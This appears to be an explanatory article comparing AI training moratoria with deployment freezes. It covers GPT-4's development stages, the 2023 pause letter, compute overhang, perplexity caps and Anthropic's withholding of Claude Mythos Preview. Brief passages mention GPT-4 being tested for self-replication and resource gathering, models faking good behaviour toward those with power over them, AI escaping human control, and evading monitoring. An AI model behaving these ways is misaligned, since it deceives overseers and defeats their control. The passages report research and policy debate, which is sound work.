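# Training moratoria and deployment freezes as ways to slow AI

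## What a training moratorium and a deployment freeze each stop

Training moratoria and deployment freezes both apply to frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability that exists at the time. Under a training moratorium, developers stop training new models above some level of computing power or capability. Under a deployment freeze, they stop releasing new models to the public but may still train models and use them internally. People often call either one a "pause", which doesn't specify whether training or release stops.

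The two measures can apply to the same model at points many months apart. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it on 14 March 2023. For those seven months, the company had a model stronger than any on the market.

### The stages of a model's life

A frontier model passes through six or seven stages between its first training run and its widest release. These stages often overlap and repeat, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), so their order is only approximate.

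In pretraining, the first stage, the developer feeds the model a large body of text and other data, and the model learns to predict what comes next. This stage often takes the most computing power and data, as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes, so it is the natural target for anyone who wants to control AI by controlling chips. Pretraining produces a base model, which is a set of numbers called weights that anyone with a copy can run. At this point, only the developer's staff have a copy.

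GPT-4's base model already had most of the ability that later impressed the public. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) states that the base model did as well on average on multiple-choice exam questions as the version with further training. But it was awkward to use because it needed carefully worded prompts even to answer a question, according to OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-4*.

Reinforcement learning (RL) comes next. The model tries tasks, and training adjusts its weights towards whatever earns a high score. For GPT-4, much of the score came from human labellers marking which outputs they preferred, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. OpenAI also rewarded the model for refusing requests for harmful content. The company's safety documentation compares two versions from this stage: GPT-4-early, which followed instructions but had minimal safeguards, and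 GPT-4-launch, which was trained further to be helpful and harmless.

In 2022, training after pretraining mostly steered abilities that the model already had. Developers now get more of their capability gains from work done after pretraining, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of the international report. A moratorium on pretraining alone would therefore stop less today than it would have in 2022.

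OpenAI wrote in GPT-4's system card, the safety document it published with the model, that GPT-4 "finished training" in August 2022. The company's co-founder Greg Brockman has since given the day as 8 August. But OpenAI also describes working for six months before launch to make the model safer and more obedient to its users, partly through RL, so "finished training" most likely means that pretraining was over.

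Testing began that same August, when OpenAI started recruiting outside experts. More than 50, in fields from cybersecurity to chemistry and nuclear risk, eventually probed the versions of the model that OpenAI gave them. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources without human help, and found it ineffective at both. But ARC could not train the model further for the task (fine-tuning), and it never had the final version, which could handle longer inputs and solved problems better. Some of the evidence from testing goes back into training. After the experts' work, OpenAI collected extra data to teach GPT-4 to refuse questions about making dangerous chemicals. The company ran adversarial tests on the launch version on 10 March 2023, four days before release.

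Meanwhile the developer's staff can use the model. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study by Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, calls this internal deployment and defines it as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. The whole company may have access, or only a few teams or executives, and the safeguards may be weaker than on a public model. Other AI systems inside the company may also use the model. OpenAI's staff used GPT-4 for customer support, sales, content moderation and programming, and to help people evaluate AI output. OpenAI announced this only on launch day and did not say when it had begun.

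AI companies now commonly use models internally for long periods. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), a commentary in AI Frontiers, reports that the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each spent months inside the company before release. One OpenAI model had reached gold-medal level in the most prestigious mathematics competition, and the company planned to hold it back for months more. Some models are never released. Google trained a coding assistant on its proprietary data and kept it for its own engineers.

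In a limited release, the developer gives a chosen set of outside partners access to a model. For example, OpenAI gave a single partner access to GPT-4's ability to read images while everyone else had text only. Partners can use the model and learn what it does, but the developer keeps the weights and can end their access.

Public release opens the model to anyone who signs up or pays. OpenAI launched GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 (Guzman, 2023, *OpenAI releases a ‘still limited’ GPT-4*, Fortune), but access was still restricted. ChatGPT Plus subscribers could use it up to a cap, and software developers had to join a waiting list for the API, which lets other companies' programs send requests to the model. Some people had already used GPT-4 because Microsoft had built an early version into Bing Chat, launched on 7 February. A rule against "release" would have needed to specify whether the Bing Chat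 launch counted.

Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI asked forecasters with good track records how the timing and style of the launch would affect the race among AI developers. They predicted that delaying the release by a further six months would reduce the acceleration. OpenAI described its forecasting method as experimental, so the prediction is weak evidence. The episode does show that a developer considered something close to a deployment freeze on one model before releasing it.

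Some developers also publish a model's weights, though OpenAI never did so with GPT-4. Once weights are public, outsiders can fine-tune the model, reuse it and pass it on. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025) treats this as a phase of an open model's life cycle. The developer then loses control of the model. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), it can't revise choices made in training, and copies become hard to trace as versions spread.

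### Where each measure cuts in

A training moratorium halts pretraining, at the start of this sequence, and wider versions also halt RL. A deployment freeze blocks public release, near the end, so developers can continue all the work between pretraining and release.

| Activity | Under a training moratorium | Under a deployment freeze |
|---|---|---|
| Training new frontier models | Stops | Continues |
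| Research on methods, including small training runs | Continues | Continues |
| Internal use | Continues, with models that already exist | Continues, with stronger models as they arrive |
| First public release of a model that has finished training | Can go ahead | Stops |
| Public use of models already released | Continues | Continues |

If a moratorium on pretraining had begun on 1 January 2023, OpenAI could still have launched GPT-4 that March, because the model had already been pretrained, but it could not have started training a larger successor. A deployment freeze from the same day would have left the public with GPT-3.5, the older model then behind ChatGPT, while OpenAI's staff could have kept using GPT-4 and training new models. The capability that accumulates unreleased during such a freeze is called deployment overhang.

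OpenAI turned GPT-4-early into GPT-4-launch through further training, much of it aimed at safety. A January moratorium that also covered RL could have left the company with a rougher model that it was not allowed to improve. Anyone who drafts a training moratorium has to decide whether to exempt safety training and, if so, how to tell it apart from training that adds capability, which is hard when both use the same technique.

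Research on methods survives both measures, and it can take a developer a long way. Shortly after the GPT-4 run started, OpenAI predicted how well the finished model would do by extrapolating from much smaller ones. It fitted the curve

L(C) = aC^b + c

where C is the computing power that goes into training, L is the final loss (a measure of the model's errors in prediction), and c is the part of the loss that remains however much computing power the developer adds. OpenAI estimated the constants a, b and c from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. The curve still gave GPT-4's final loss with high accuracy. With models up to a thousandth of the size in computing terms, OpenAI also predicted GPT-4's pass rate on part of HumanEval, a set of programming problems. It found some other abilities hard to predict.

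Runs that small would fall far below any threshold near the frontier. Developers could use a moratorium to refine their methods and be ready afterward to train a better model than the one they had shelved. The term "compute overhang" covers this effect, among others.

The scope of a deployment freeze depends on what "deploy" means. Apollo Research examined more than twenty enacted and proposed legal texts on AI from the United States and the European Union, and found that in many of them the word could cover more than public or commercial release. Some definitions explicitly include a developer's internal use. A freeze on public release still allows internal deployment, and it also allows limited release unless its terms rule that out. A freeze that also banned internal use would be far harsher, because the company could finish training a model and then have no lawful way to use it.

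### Full and partial halts

A full training moratorium would bind every developer and cover every stage of training above its threshold. A partial one might bind a single company, cover pretraining but not RL, or set the threshold so high that only the largest runs stop. A common version in the 2023 debates would have banned training models with more compute than GPT-4. OpenAI had declined to publish GPT-4's training compute, so outsiders could only estimate that threshold.

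Who takes part in a halt matters as much as what it covers. The essay *What’s in a Pause?* argues that a halt by one company or country is not credible without assurances and would give an advantage to the least responsible developers. It favors an agreement among countries and international corporations that exempts existing systems.

Deployment freezes can be partial too. A forum proposal, *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?*, would have developers agree on a minimum gap between each company's frontier releases. The gap would start at, say, two weeks and grow by two weeks after each release, up to perhaps 12 or 24 weeks. A "frontier release" would mean the first public deployment of a model above an agreed level of capability or computing power, so minor updates would not count.

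The scheme is attractive because outsiders can check a release date far more easily than they can check what a data centre is doing. Somebody would still have to judge which models cross the threshold, as the proposal acknowledges. The larger weakness is that the scheme does not slow training. A developer could use the longer gap for safety tests, as intended, or to build a bigger model.

### Withdrawing a model already in use

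A freeze on new releases leaves existing models available. Withdrawing a model is a separate, routine step. OpenAI classifies the models in its API as active, deprecated (it has announced a shutdown date, but customers can still use the model) or shut down. Generally available models get at least six months' notice, though the August 2026 version of OpenAI's *Deprecations* page allowed faster shutdowns where safety or compliance required them.

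OpenAI retired GPT-4 slowly. At launch it planned to support the original version, gpt-4-0314, until June 2023, but it did not shut that version down in the API until 26 March 2026. It shut down the remaining GPT-4 versions on 23 October 2026, more than three and a half years after GPT-4's release. Some customers may be able to keep using an old model after its shutdown by arranging dedicated capacity.

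A developer can also reverse a withdrawal. OpenAI removed a later model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5, then brought it back after some paying users asked for more time. In January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on 13 February but leave the API unchanged for the time being. OpenAI could do all this because it held the weights. A developer that has published a model's weights can stop offering the model, but copies held elsewhere keep working.

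Both measures allow much AI work to continue. The open questions are whether a slowdown does more good by stopping stronger models from being built or by keeping them from the public once they exist, and what drawbacks each approach has. AI companies and governments have tried versions of both since 2023, and there is a longer record of similar measures in weapons treaties and biotechnology.

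## The 2023 call for a six-month halt to training

The best-known call for a training moratorium is the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The institute (FLI) is a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from AI, nuclear weapons and biotechnology. Its letter called on all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The halt was to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer, and the letter said governments should impose a moratorium if the companies didn't agree quickly. Fortune (2023) noted a week later that the letter gave no method of verification.

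FLI wanted labs and independent experts to spend the six months writing shared safety protocols for advanced AI, and outside experts to audit those protocols. Meanwhile, labs could keep improving the accuracy and reliability of their existing systems.

### Why the letter aimed at training

The danger that FLI described begins when a developer trains a model, before anyone decides whether to release it. The letter warned of a race towards "ever-larger unpredictable black-box models with emergent capabilities", meaning abilities that appear as models grow and that their developers did not foresee. If nobody can predict what a larger model will be able to do, a rule that covers only release still allows a developer to create a model with unexpected abilities.

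There were also practical reasons to target large training runs. According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), very few companies could train a model larger than GPT-4, and the total computation in a training run was a good proxy for the power of the resulting model. A rule could therefore apply to every run above a computation threshold. FLI wanted people to keep using products already on the market, and hoped for a long "AI summer" in which society benefited from existing models and had time to adapt to them.

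When the six months ended, the Future of Life Institute also called for controls on release. Its *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) recommended that governments register large concentrations of computing power and license the deployment of powerful systems only after developers had proved them safe.

### Who signed, and what developers did next

The Decoder listed Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Emad Mostaque of the image-generation company Stability AI among the early signatories. Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio and Berkeley professor Stuart Russell had advised FLI on the text and also signed. So did three researchers at DeepMind, Google's sister company. The list was unreliable at first because someone shared the letter before its planned publication and others added false names. By September more than 30,000 people had signed.

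Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did not sign the letter. He complained that it lacked "technical nuance", according to eMarketer's *Project Magi, X.AI, and GPT-4 improvements mean AI’s frenetic pace not slowing*. Google continued Project Magi, its plan to build AI into search, and Musk wanted to build his own AI company, X.AI, despite having signed. OpenAI said it had not begun to train GPT-5 but kept improving GPT-4, a distinction that eMarketer suspected was mostly semantic.

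The halt proposed in the letter would have allowed a company to keep improving GPT-4 and preparing its successor. Most people in a later debate on the subject thought that developers would need more than six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway, so the halt might not have stopped any runs.

Gizmodo (2023) judged that work on AI sped up over the six months. Max Tegmark, FLI's president, told The Guardian (2023) that he had never expected the letter to stop the companies, which he described as stuck in a "race to the bottom". The psychologist Gary Marcus, who had signed the letter, complained that there had been plenty of talk but no new laws.

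The letter had more effect on politics. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) credits it with making it normal to voice deep fears about AI, and reports that the White House, European regulators and China took steps on AI rules in the months that followed. Other causes contributed, especially ChatGPT's popularity, so the letter's effect is hard to judge. Reid Hoffman, co-founder of the AI company Inflection, thought the letter had damaged its authors' credibility with the developers they needed to persuade.

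### Compute overhang

The main objection to a temporary halt is that developers will rush to make up the lost ground afterwards. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, the blogger Scott Alexander's summary of a September 2023 debate on pausing AI, explains the reasoning. AI improves through better methods and through more and faster chips. A halt to large training runs slows work on methods a little, since researchers have fewer big models on which to try ideas, but it doesn't slow the growth in chips. When the halt ends, every developer starts using the hardware that arrived during it, and progress that would have come in small steps comes in one jump. On this view, small steps are safer because developers can find and fix faults in a slightly stronger model before they build a much stronger one.

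The size of the jump depends on how fast training compute grows. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, put the growth for top models at 1.5 billion-fold over fourteen years. The fourteenth root of 1.5 billion is about 4.5, so the average is a factor of 4.5 a year. If the largest run before the halt used C₀ of compute, and the supply of chips keeps growing at that rate, then the largest run that a developer can start after a halt of T years is

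C(T) = C₀ × 4.5^T

C₀ here is 10^26 FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic that chips perform). According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, some estimates of the largest training run by Musk's company xAI are close to that figure.

| Length of halt | Largest run on the day it ends | Multiple of the last run before it |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP | 2.1 |
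| 1 year | 4.5 × 10^26 FLOP | 4.5 |
| 2 years | 2.0 × 10^27 FLOP | 20 |
| 3 years | 9.1 × 10^27 FLOP | 91 |

Better methods add to this. If researchers halve the compute needed for a given result during a one-year halt, the first run afterwards is equivalent to a run of 9 × 10^26 FLOP with the old methods, nine times the size of the last run before the halt.

The industry has already been through a jump in training compute larger than 4.5-fold. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, recounts that OpenAI used about ten times as much pretraining compute for GPT-4.5 as for GPT-4, then quietly retired the model. The essay describes little other growth in pretraining runs since GPT-4, so 4.5 a year may well overstate how fast single runs grow today. At that rate, an abrupt end to a three-year halt would allow a ninetyfold jump, which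 nobody has experienced.

The example also shows a second weakness. Without a halt, the developer would train several models of intermediate size and then start the same 4.5 × 10^26 run on about the same day. The halt therefore removes the intermediate models and barely delays the large one. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, the Substack writer felipecalerof makes this criticism of the 2023 letter. The post argues that what matters is how long the world spends in a "critical window", when models are close enough to dangerous for preparation to be most useful. A short halt well before the window doesn't lengthen it, and if developers catch up during the window, the halt shortens it.

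The most direct reply is to cap the chips as well. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose production quotas, export controls, a global chip register, and hardware that blocks training above a set amount of compute. If chip supply stops growing, only better methods build up during the halt. But chips that train models also run them, so a quota would limit the use of existing AI, which FLI had meant to spare. felipecalerof rejects limits on chip factories because of that sort of collateral damage.

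Another reply is to stage the restart. Suppose regulators end a one-year halt by letting the maximum size of a training run double every three months. Each step is then at most a factor of two, and the cap catches up with the old trend after about fourteen months. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher who took part in the 2023 debate, doubted that governments would manage such an orderly restart. She expected the lifting of a moratorium to become a political fight, with pressure to finish lifting it quickly as countries outside it caught up.

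A long halt might also reduce the overhang it creates. Chip makers improve by producing in volume, so several years of weaker demand would slow their progress. felipecalerof raises this possibility and admits that it depends on uncertain questions about the industry's economics.

During a halt, companies could tighten security and governments could hire inspectors and write laws, none of which requires a stronger model. FLI's list included new regulators, audits, liability for harm and tracking of large computing clusters. FLI conceded that these would take longer than six months, but hoped the halt would build the political will for them. A six-month halt is short enough that overhang is a weak objection to it, but it also leaves little time for the work that would justify it.

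### Whether safety research needs stronger models

Nearly all the participants in the September 2023 debate thought advanced AI was dangerous. According to Alexander, the organisers could not find one to defend the simple six-month halt, although many had signed the letter.

Belrose opposed any pause, mainly because she thought it would hamper alignment research, the work of getting AI systems to pursue what their developers intend. She argued that researchers make progress by trying a method on a real model, seeing where it fails and correcting it. A moratorium would confine them to models no stronger than GPT-4, which she thought developers could already align fairly well. She pointed to the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when safety researchers had no general-purpose model to study and worked mostly from theory. In her view, that work achieved little and left the field with misleading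 ideas. She also argued that the jump in capability at the end of a halt would do further damage, because researchers would have less time to study each new model before the next.

Her remaining objections were about enforcement. She argued that developers would move to countries outside the moratorium or exploit the definition of a frontier model, for instance by building a model that has fewer weights but uses them more efficiently. The least cautious researchers would be the most willing to leave.

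Daniel Filan disputed her account of the history. He replied that the early theorists had got some things right, and that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had even described something like the direction alignment research later took. Alexander concluded that Bostrom's theory had been useful but that most of his practical guesses now looked outdated.

Others disputed the claim that alignment was going well. Belrose had cited developers' success in making language models polite and cooperative. Steven Byrnes and Rafael Harth objected that a model might behave well towards people who have power over it while holding other aims, in which case its good behaviour is no evidence of alignment. The debate did not settle this central question. If good behaviour in today's models is real evidence of alignment, work on successive models is a reasonable way to make stronger ones safe; otherwise, continued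 training may produce a model that passes every test and is still dangerous.

Some participants agreed with Belrose that researchers learn most from advanced models, but drew a different conclusion. They argued that the halt should come as late as possible, just before AI becomes dangerous, and last about as long as the leading developers' lead over less careful rivals. Alexander calls this the "surgical pause". A leading company could do it alone, but nobody knows exactly when AI is about to become dangerous or how large the lead is.

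Belrose's argument is also partly out of date. She objected to freezing research at the level of GPT-4, but a halt called in late 2026 would leave researchers with far stronger models to study. They still couldn't study the next generation, which may have new faults.

David Manheim, who favoured a pause run by a regulator that tests new frontier models, came to think that the two sides differed mainly in their predictions and hardly at all in their values. People who expected alignment to go well opposed a pause, and most pessimists were open to evidence that a particular system was safe.

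### What a limit on single runs misses

In 2023 the size of a training run was a fair guide to a model's abilities. It has become a much poorer one.

One reason is reinforcement learning (RL). OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss (their error in predicting text), but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that they scored 127 and 149 on a common scale of capability. Much of the difference came from RL. A limit on total training compute would capture that gain, which a limit on pretraining would miss, provided that regulators add each round of RL to the pretraining beneath it rather than treating it as a separate, smaller run.

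Developers can also improve results without training, by giving a model more computing power for each answer so that it reasons for longer. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that AI laws in several jurisdictions rested on the assumption that progress comes from ever larger pretraining runs, just as companies were turning to this alternative. Under a training moratorium, a developer could use its idle training chips to let its best existing model reason for longer.

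Any fixed compute threshold becomes less effective as training methods improve. The research group Epoch AI describes how better software lets developers reach the same capability with less compute. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish gave an example in December 2026, reported by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). He said that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP in a single run. A cap at 10^26, the starting point in the example above, would not have stopped them. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that experts lower the threshold whenever a model matches an older one's test results with less compute, which requires good tests and a regulator that can act fast.

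Finally, existing models now do much of the research. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude was writing the large majority of the code added to the company's codebase (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). A developer could use those models during a training moratorium to find better training methods, and it would then have a larger overhang at the end than the table suggests.

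felipecalerof's answer is to limit all the compute that a company spends on research and development. Final training runs account for only about a tenth of it, by an estimate for one lab in one year, and the rest goes on things like experiments and generating training data. The proposal has three layers:

- a hard cap on each company's total research compute per year, which regulators could raise for a company that shows it can manage faster progress safely;
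- a tax on research compute that rises as a company approaches the cap;
- a cap on single training runs, so that no company can pour its whole allowance into one giant model.

Failed runs and internal use of AI whose output helps research would count toward the limit, so it would cover automated research. Serving customers would not count, so the scheme would not restrict deployment.

A cap on research compute would be harder to enforce than a limit on large training runs, because a big training run is one large job on one set of machines, while research is thousands of small ones. Inspectors could estimate research compute by subtracting the compute used to serve customers from the total a company owns, but a dishonest company could label research as customer service or split itself into several firms. The cap would also restrict the leading companies first and let others catch up, which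 makes some risks worse.

### From limits on runs to limits on capability

Later proposals relied less on the size of the training run. In October 2025 FLI released a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that would far surpass people at nearly every task. The ban would last until there was broad scientific agreement that developers could proceed safely and controllably, and strong public support. Five Nobel laureates signed, along with religious leaders and political figures from left and right, and the AI Safety Newsletter called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. FLI's website now lists about 134,000 signatures, more than four times the total for the 2023 letter. But the statement gives no test for which training runs would be banned, though the 2023 letter had at least attempted one by naming GPT-4.

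In 2026 AI developers took up the idea of slowing down. In June OpenAI proposed an international body with the power to slow frontier development, days after Anthropic had called for the option to pause, as The Decoder reported. In July more than 1,200 employees of leading labs asked the US government to support work on the tools that a slowdown would need, though they did not yet ask for a slowdown itself. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training that summer after security incidents, according to Nolan (2026). By September Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, was writing that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer (quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026).

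Pachocki followed this in November with a proposed yardstick, perplexity. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported it as a call for limits across the industry. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining. If L is the average loss per token (a word or piece of a word), then

perplexity = e^L

A perplexity of 8 means that the model's predictions of the next token are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better. Labs would agree on limits based on this and other measurements, and would cross each one only when they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Unlike a cap on compute, a perplexity limit also accounts for better pretraining methods. A researcher quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) emphasised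 this advantage.

On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman gave the idea a broader purpose in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that labs would have to demonstrate safeguards before each increase in capability. Altman and Brockman argue that even a perfectly aligned system might escape human control if it were far beyond human understanding. Their proposal would restrict what companies build, so it would cover models they never release.

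Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's loss curve, but found three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. First, loss leaves out the effect of reinforcement learning (RL). Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index, and GPT-4.5 scored below o3 despite having the lower loss. Second, developers can change the measured loss through how they train and evaluate a model. Third, a cap on loss would push companies towards more RL, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous.

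In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, from the same week, Ivanov compared models with published weights and estimated that capability at constant perplexity still rose 52 per cent as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier (95 per cent confidence interval 35 to 75). If that holds for the leading companies, a cap on perplexity would at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it does, particularly since companies under a cap would put more effort into whatever the cap didn't cover.

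Kaplan would track together overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. Even the simplest proposed measure needs work before rivals can share a limit, because each company calculates loss on its own code. Outsiders can compare how fast two companies' loss curves fall but can't tell whose model is ahead.

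## Claude Mythos Preview: withheld from the public and used inside the company

The limits that OpenAI and Anthropic were debating in late 2026 would restrict what a company builds. Earlier that year, Anthropic had instead restricted who could use a model it had already built. Claude Mythos Preview was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so Anthropic withheld it from the general public, gave about 50 outside organisations access for defensive work, and kept using it internally. This was close to a deployment freeze on a single model, and Anthropic published a good deal about what happened during it, including inside the company.

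### From internal use to general release

While the model was in training, early results suggested that it would have very strong general abilities. Anthropic usually let staff use a new model as soon as tests during training looked acceptable. This time, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its safety document for the model, the company first kept the model out of its internal coding tools for 24 hours while a team checked whether it might damage the company's systems. The model passed, and staff began using an early version on 24 February 2026.

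Further testing showed that without human help the model could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and work out how to exploit them. On CyberGym, a benchmark built from 1,507 known flaws in real open-source software, it scored 83 per cent, against 67 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model. It was also the first frontier model to complete a simulated attack on a company network that testers thought would take an expert more than ten hours. But the simulated network had weak defences, and the model failed at a second simulated attack, on the kind of system that runs industrial equipment, so these results don't show that it could break into a well-defended company.

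On 7 April Anthropic announced that it would not make Mythos Preview generally available. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it offered the model to organisations that maintain important software, on condition that they use it only for cybersecurity work. The first group had about 50 members. On 2 June the company added about 150 more from over 15 countries, including providers of power, water and health care. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced the expansion, said that general release would need highly robust safeguards against misuse, which neither the company nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built.

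One week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released a model of this class to the public, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*. The new model came in two forms. Claude Fable 5, for general use, had extra safeguards to block high-risk tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 had the relevant safeguards lifted and went only to a small number of trusted partners. Later that month, the US government ordered access to both suspended.

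Anthropic's staff had therefore used a Mythos-class model for 15 weeks before the public could. The partners had a nine-week head start, counting from the April announcement, or longer for the things that Fable 5's safeguards still prevent the public from doing. According to Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*, Anthropic merged Project Glasswing with a separate programme for security professionals in October and sorted users into three levels of access.

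### A restriction that no policy required

Anthropic explains in a footnote to the system card that its decision to withhold the model did not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Under that policy, Anthropic assessed the risks from chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and the automation of research, and concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. It expected the risk from new kinds of chemical and biological weapons to stay low even if it released the model to everyone.

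Anthropic withheld the model because of the danger it posed in cybersecurity. The Substack writer thezvi, in *Claude Mythos*, found it alarming that the policy had not covered this danger, and somewhat reassuring that Anthropic held the model back anyway. On this view, the outcome depended on whether the company would act sensibly without a rule. A company can quickly start a freeze that rests on its own judgement, but it can also end the freeze whenever it likes, and its rivals are free to judge differently.

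*Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, a forum post, argues that the policy required Anthropic to publish an account of the model's risks within 30 days of certain internal deployments. Thirty days from 24 February ended on 26 March, and Anthropic published its account on 7 April. The post's author concludes that the company probably made a mistake, but thinks there is a stronger case over an earlier release to a small set of research customers, which may have counted as a public deployment and made the account due immediately. Both arguments depend on how one interprets the policy. Even on the stricter reading of the rule for internal use, a company could use a much stronger model for a month before telling outsiders anything about its risks.

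### How a head start is supposed to work

An attacker and a defender can use the same model to find the same flaw, but the defender has more to do afterwards. Someone has to confirm that the flaw is real and report it to the people who maintain the software. They have to write a patch, and users have to install it. If everyone gets the model on the same day, attackers may exploit many flaws before defenders have finished. A limited release gives defenders time, and for any one flaw it gives them enough time if

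t_find + t_check + t_patch + t_install < H

where H is the time until attackers have a comparable model. On 2 June Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have one within 6 to 12 months, which meant between December 2026 and June 2027. It warned that they might release their models without safeguards.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update dated 22 May, reported that the partners had already found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Several partners told Anthropic that they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare, which runs infrastructure for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Opus 4.6.

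Mozilla could fix its own browser. The update gives no figure for how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners had fixed altogether, but it does give detailed figures for open-source software, which anyone can use and which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects with Mythos Preview. The model flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them as serious. Six outside security firms, and occasionally Anthropic itself, then assessed 1,752 of the serious ones:

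- 1,587 of them (90.6 per cent) were real flaws;
- 1,094 (62.4 per cent) were real and also serious.

If the second rate held for all 6,202, the model had found nearly 3,900 serious flaws in open-source code. By then Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 (14 per cent).

### Why so few patches

The security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, called the project a fantastic piece of public relations and pointed out that maintainers had patched almost nothing. He thought there was "something fishy about the data" and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing details. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, but gave no evidence for this in the post.

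Anthropic had offered three reasons for the low number. It was still early in the 90 days that maintainers conventionally get before a flaw becomes public, so more patches were coming. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic was probably missing some patches. Open-source maintainers were also overloaded. A serious bug took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down its reports. The company had a good reason to withhold details, because publishing an unpatched flaw helps attackers, but this meant Schneier could not check the claims.

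Later figures can be used to test the first explanation. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a message to an open-source security mailing list, gives the dashboard's totals for flaws of every severity on 22 May. The dashboard's totals for 2 November (Anthropic, 2026) also include flaws found by Anthropic's other models.

| Open-source flaws, all severities | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
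|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws with a patch | 6.1% | 12.4% |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, but the number without one tripled. By November the 90 days had run out for every flaw Anthropic had reported by 22 May. Even if all 629 patches had gone to those earlier reports, maintainers would have patched only 39 per cent of them after more than five months. The true share is probably lower, because some of the patches must have fixed flaws reported later, though unannounced patches and duplicate reports could raise it somewhat. The recency of the reports therefore explains only a small part of the shortfall, and overloaded maintainers look like the better explanation.

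Findings also queue at Anthropic before they reach maintainers. In October, Anthropic said in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that its limited human capacity to check findings was the bottleneck. It had reviewed about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws. It responded by sending more findings straight to maintainers. Of the 5,087 flaws reported by November, 3,225 had gone out with no independent check, which saves Anthropic time but can create more work for maintainers.

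Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck has followed the project most closely from outside, and his verdict is harsh. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) he counts only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, an itemised list of findings that the company keeps beside its totals. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, repeated that figure in the trade press. It is about a third of the 629 that Anthropic gives as its total. Some of Garrity's other evidence is weaker than he makes it sound:

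- He found about 1,650 entries marked as duplicates and took them as a sign that other people were finding and fixing the same bugs first. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a repeat of another of the company's own findings.
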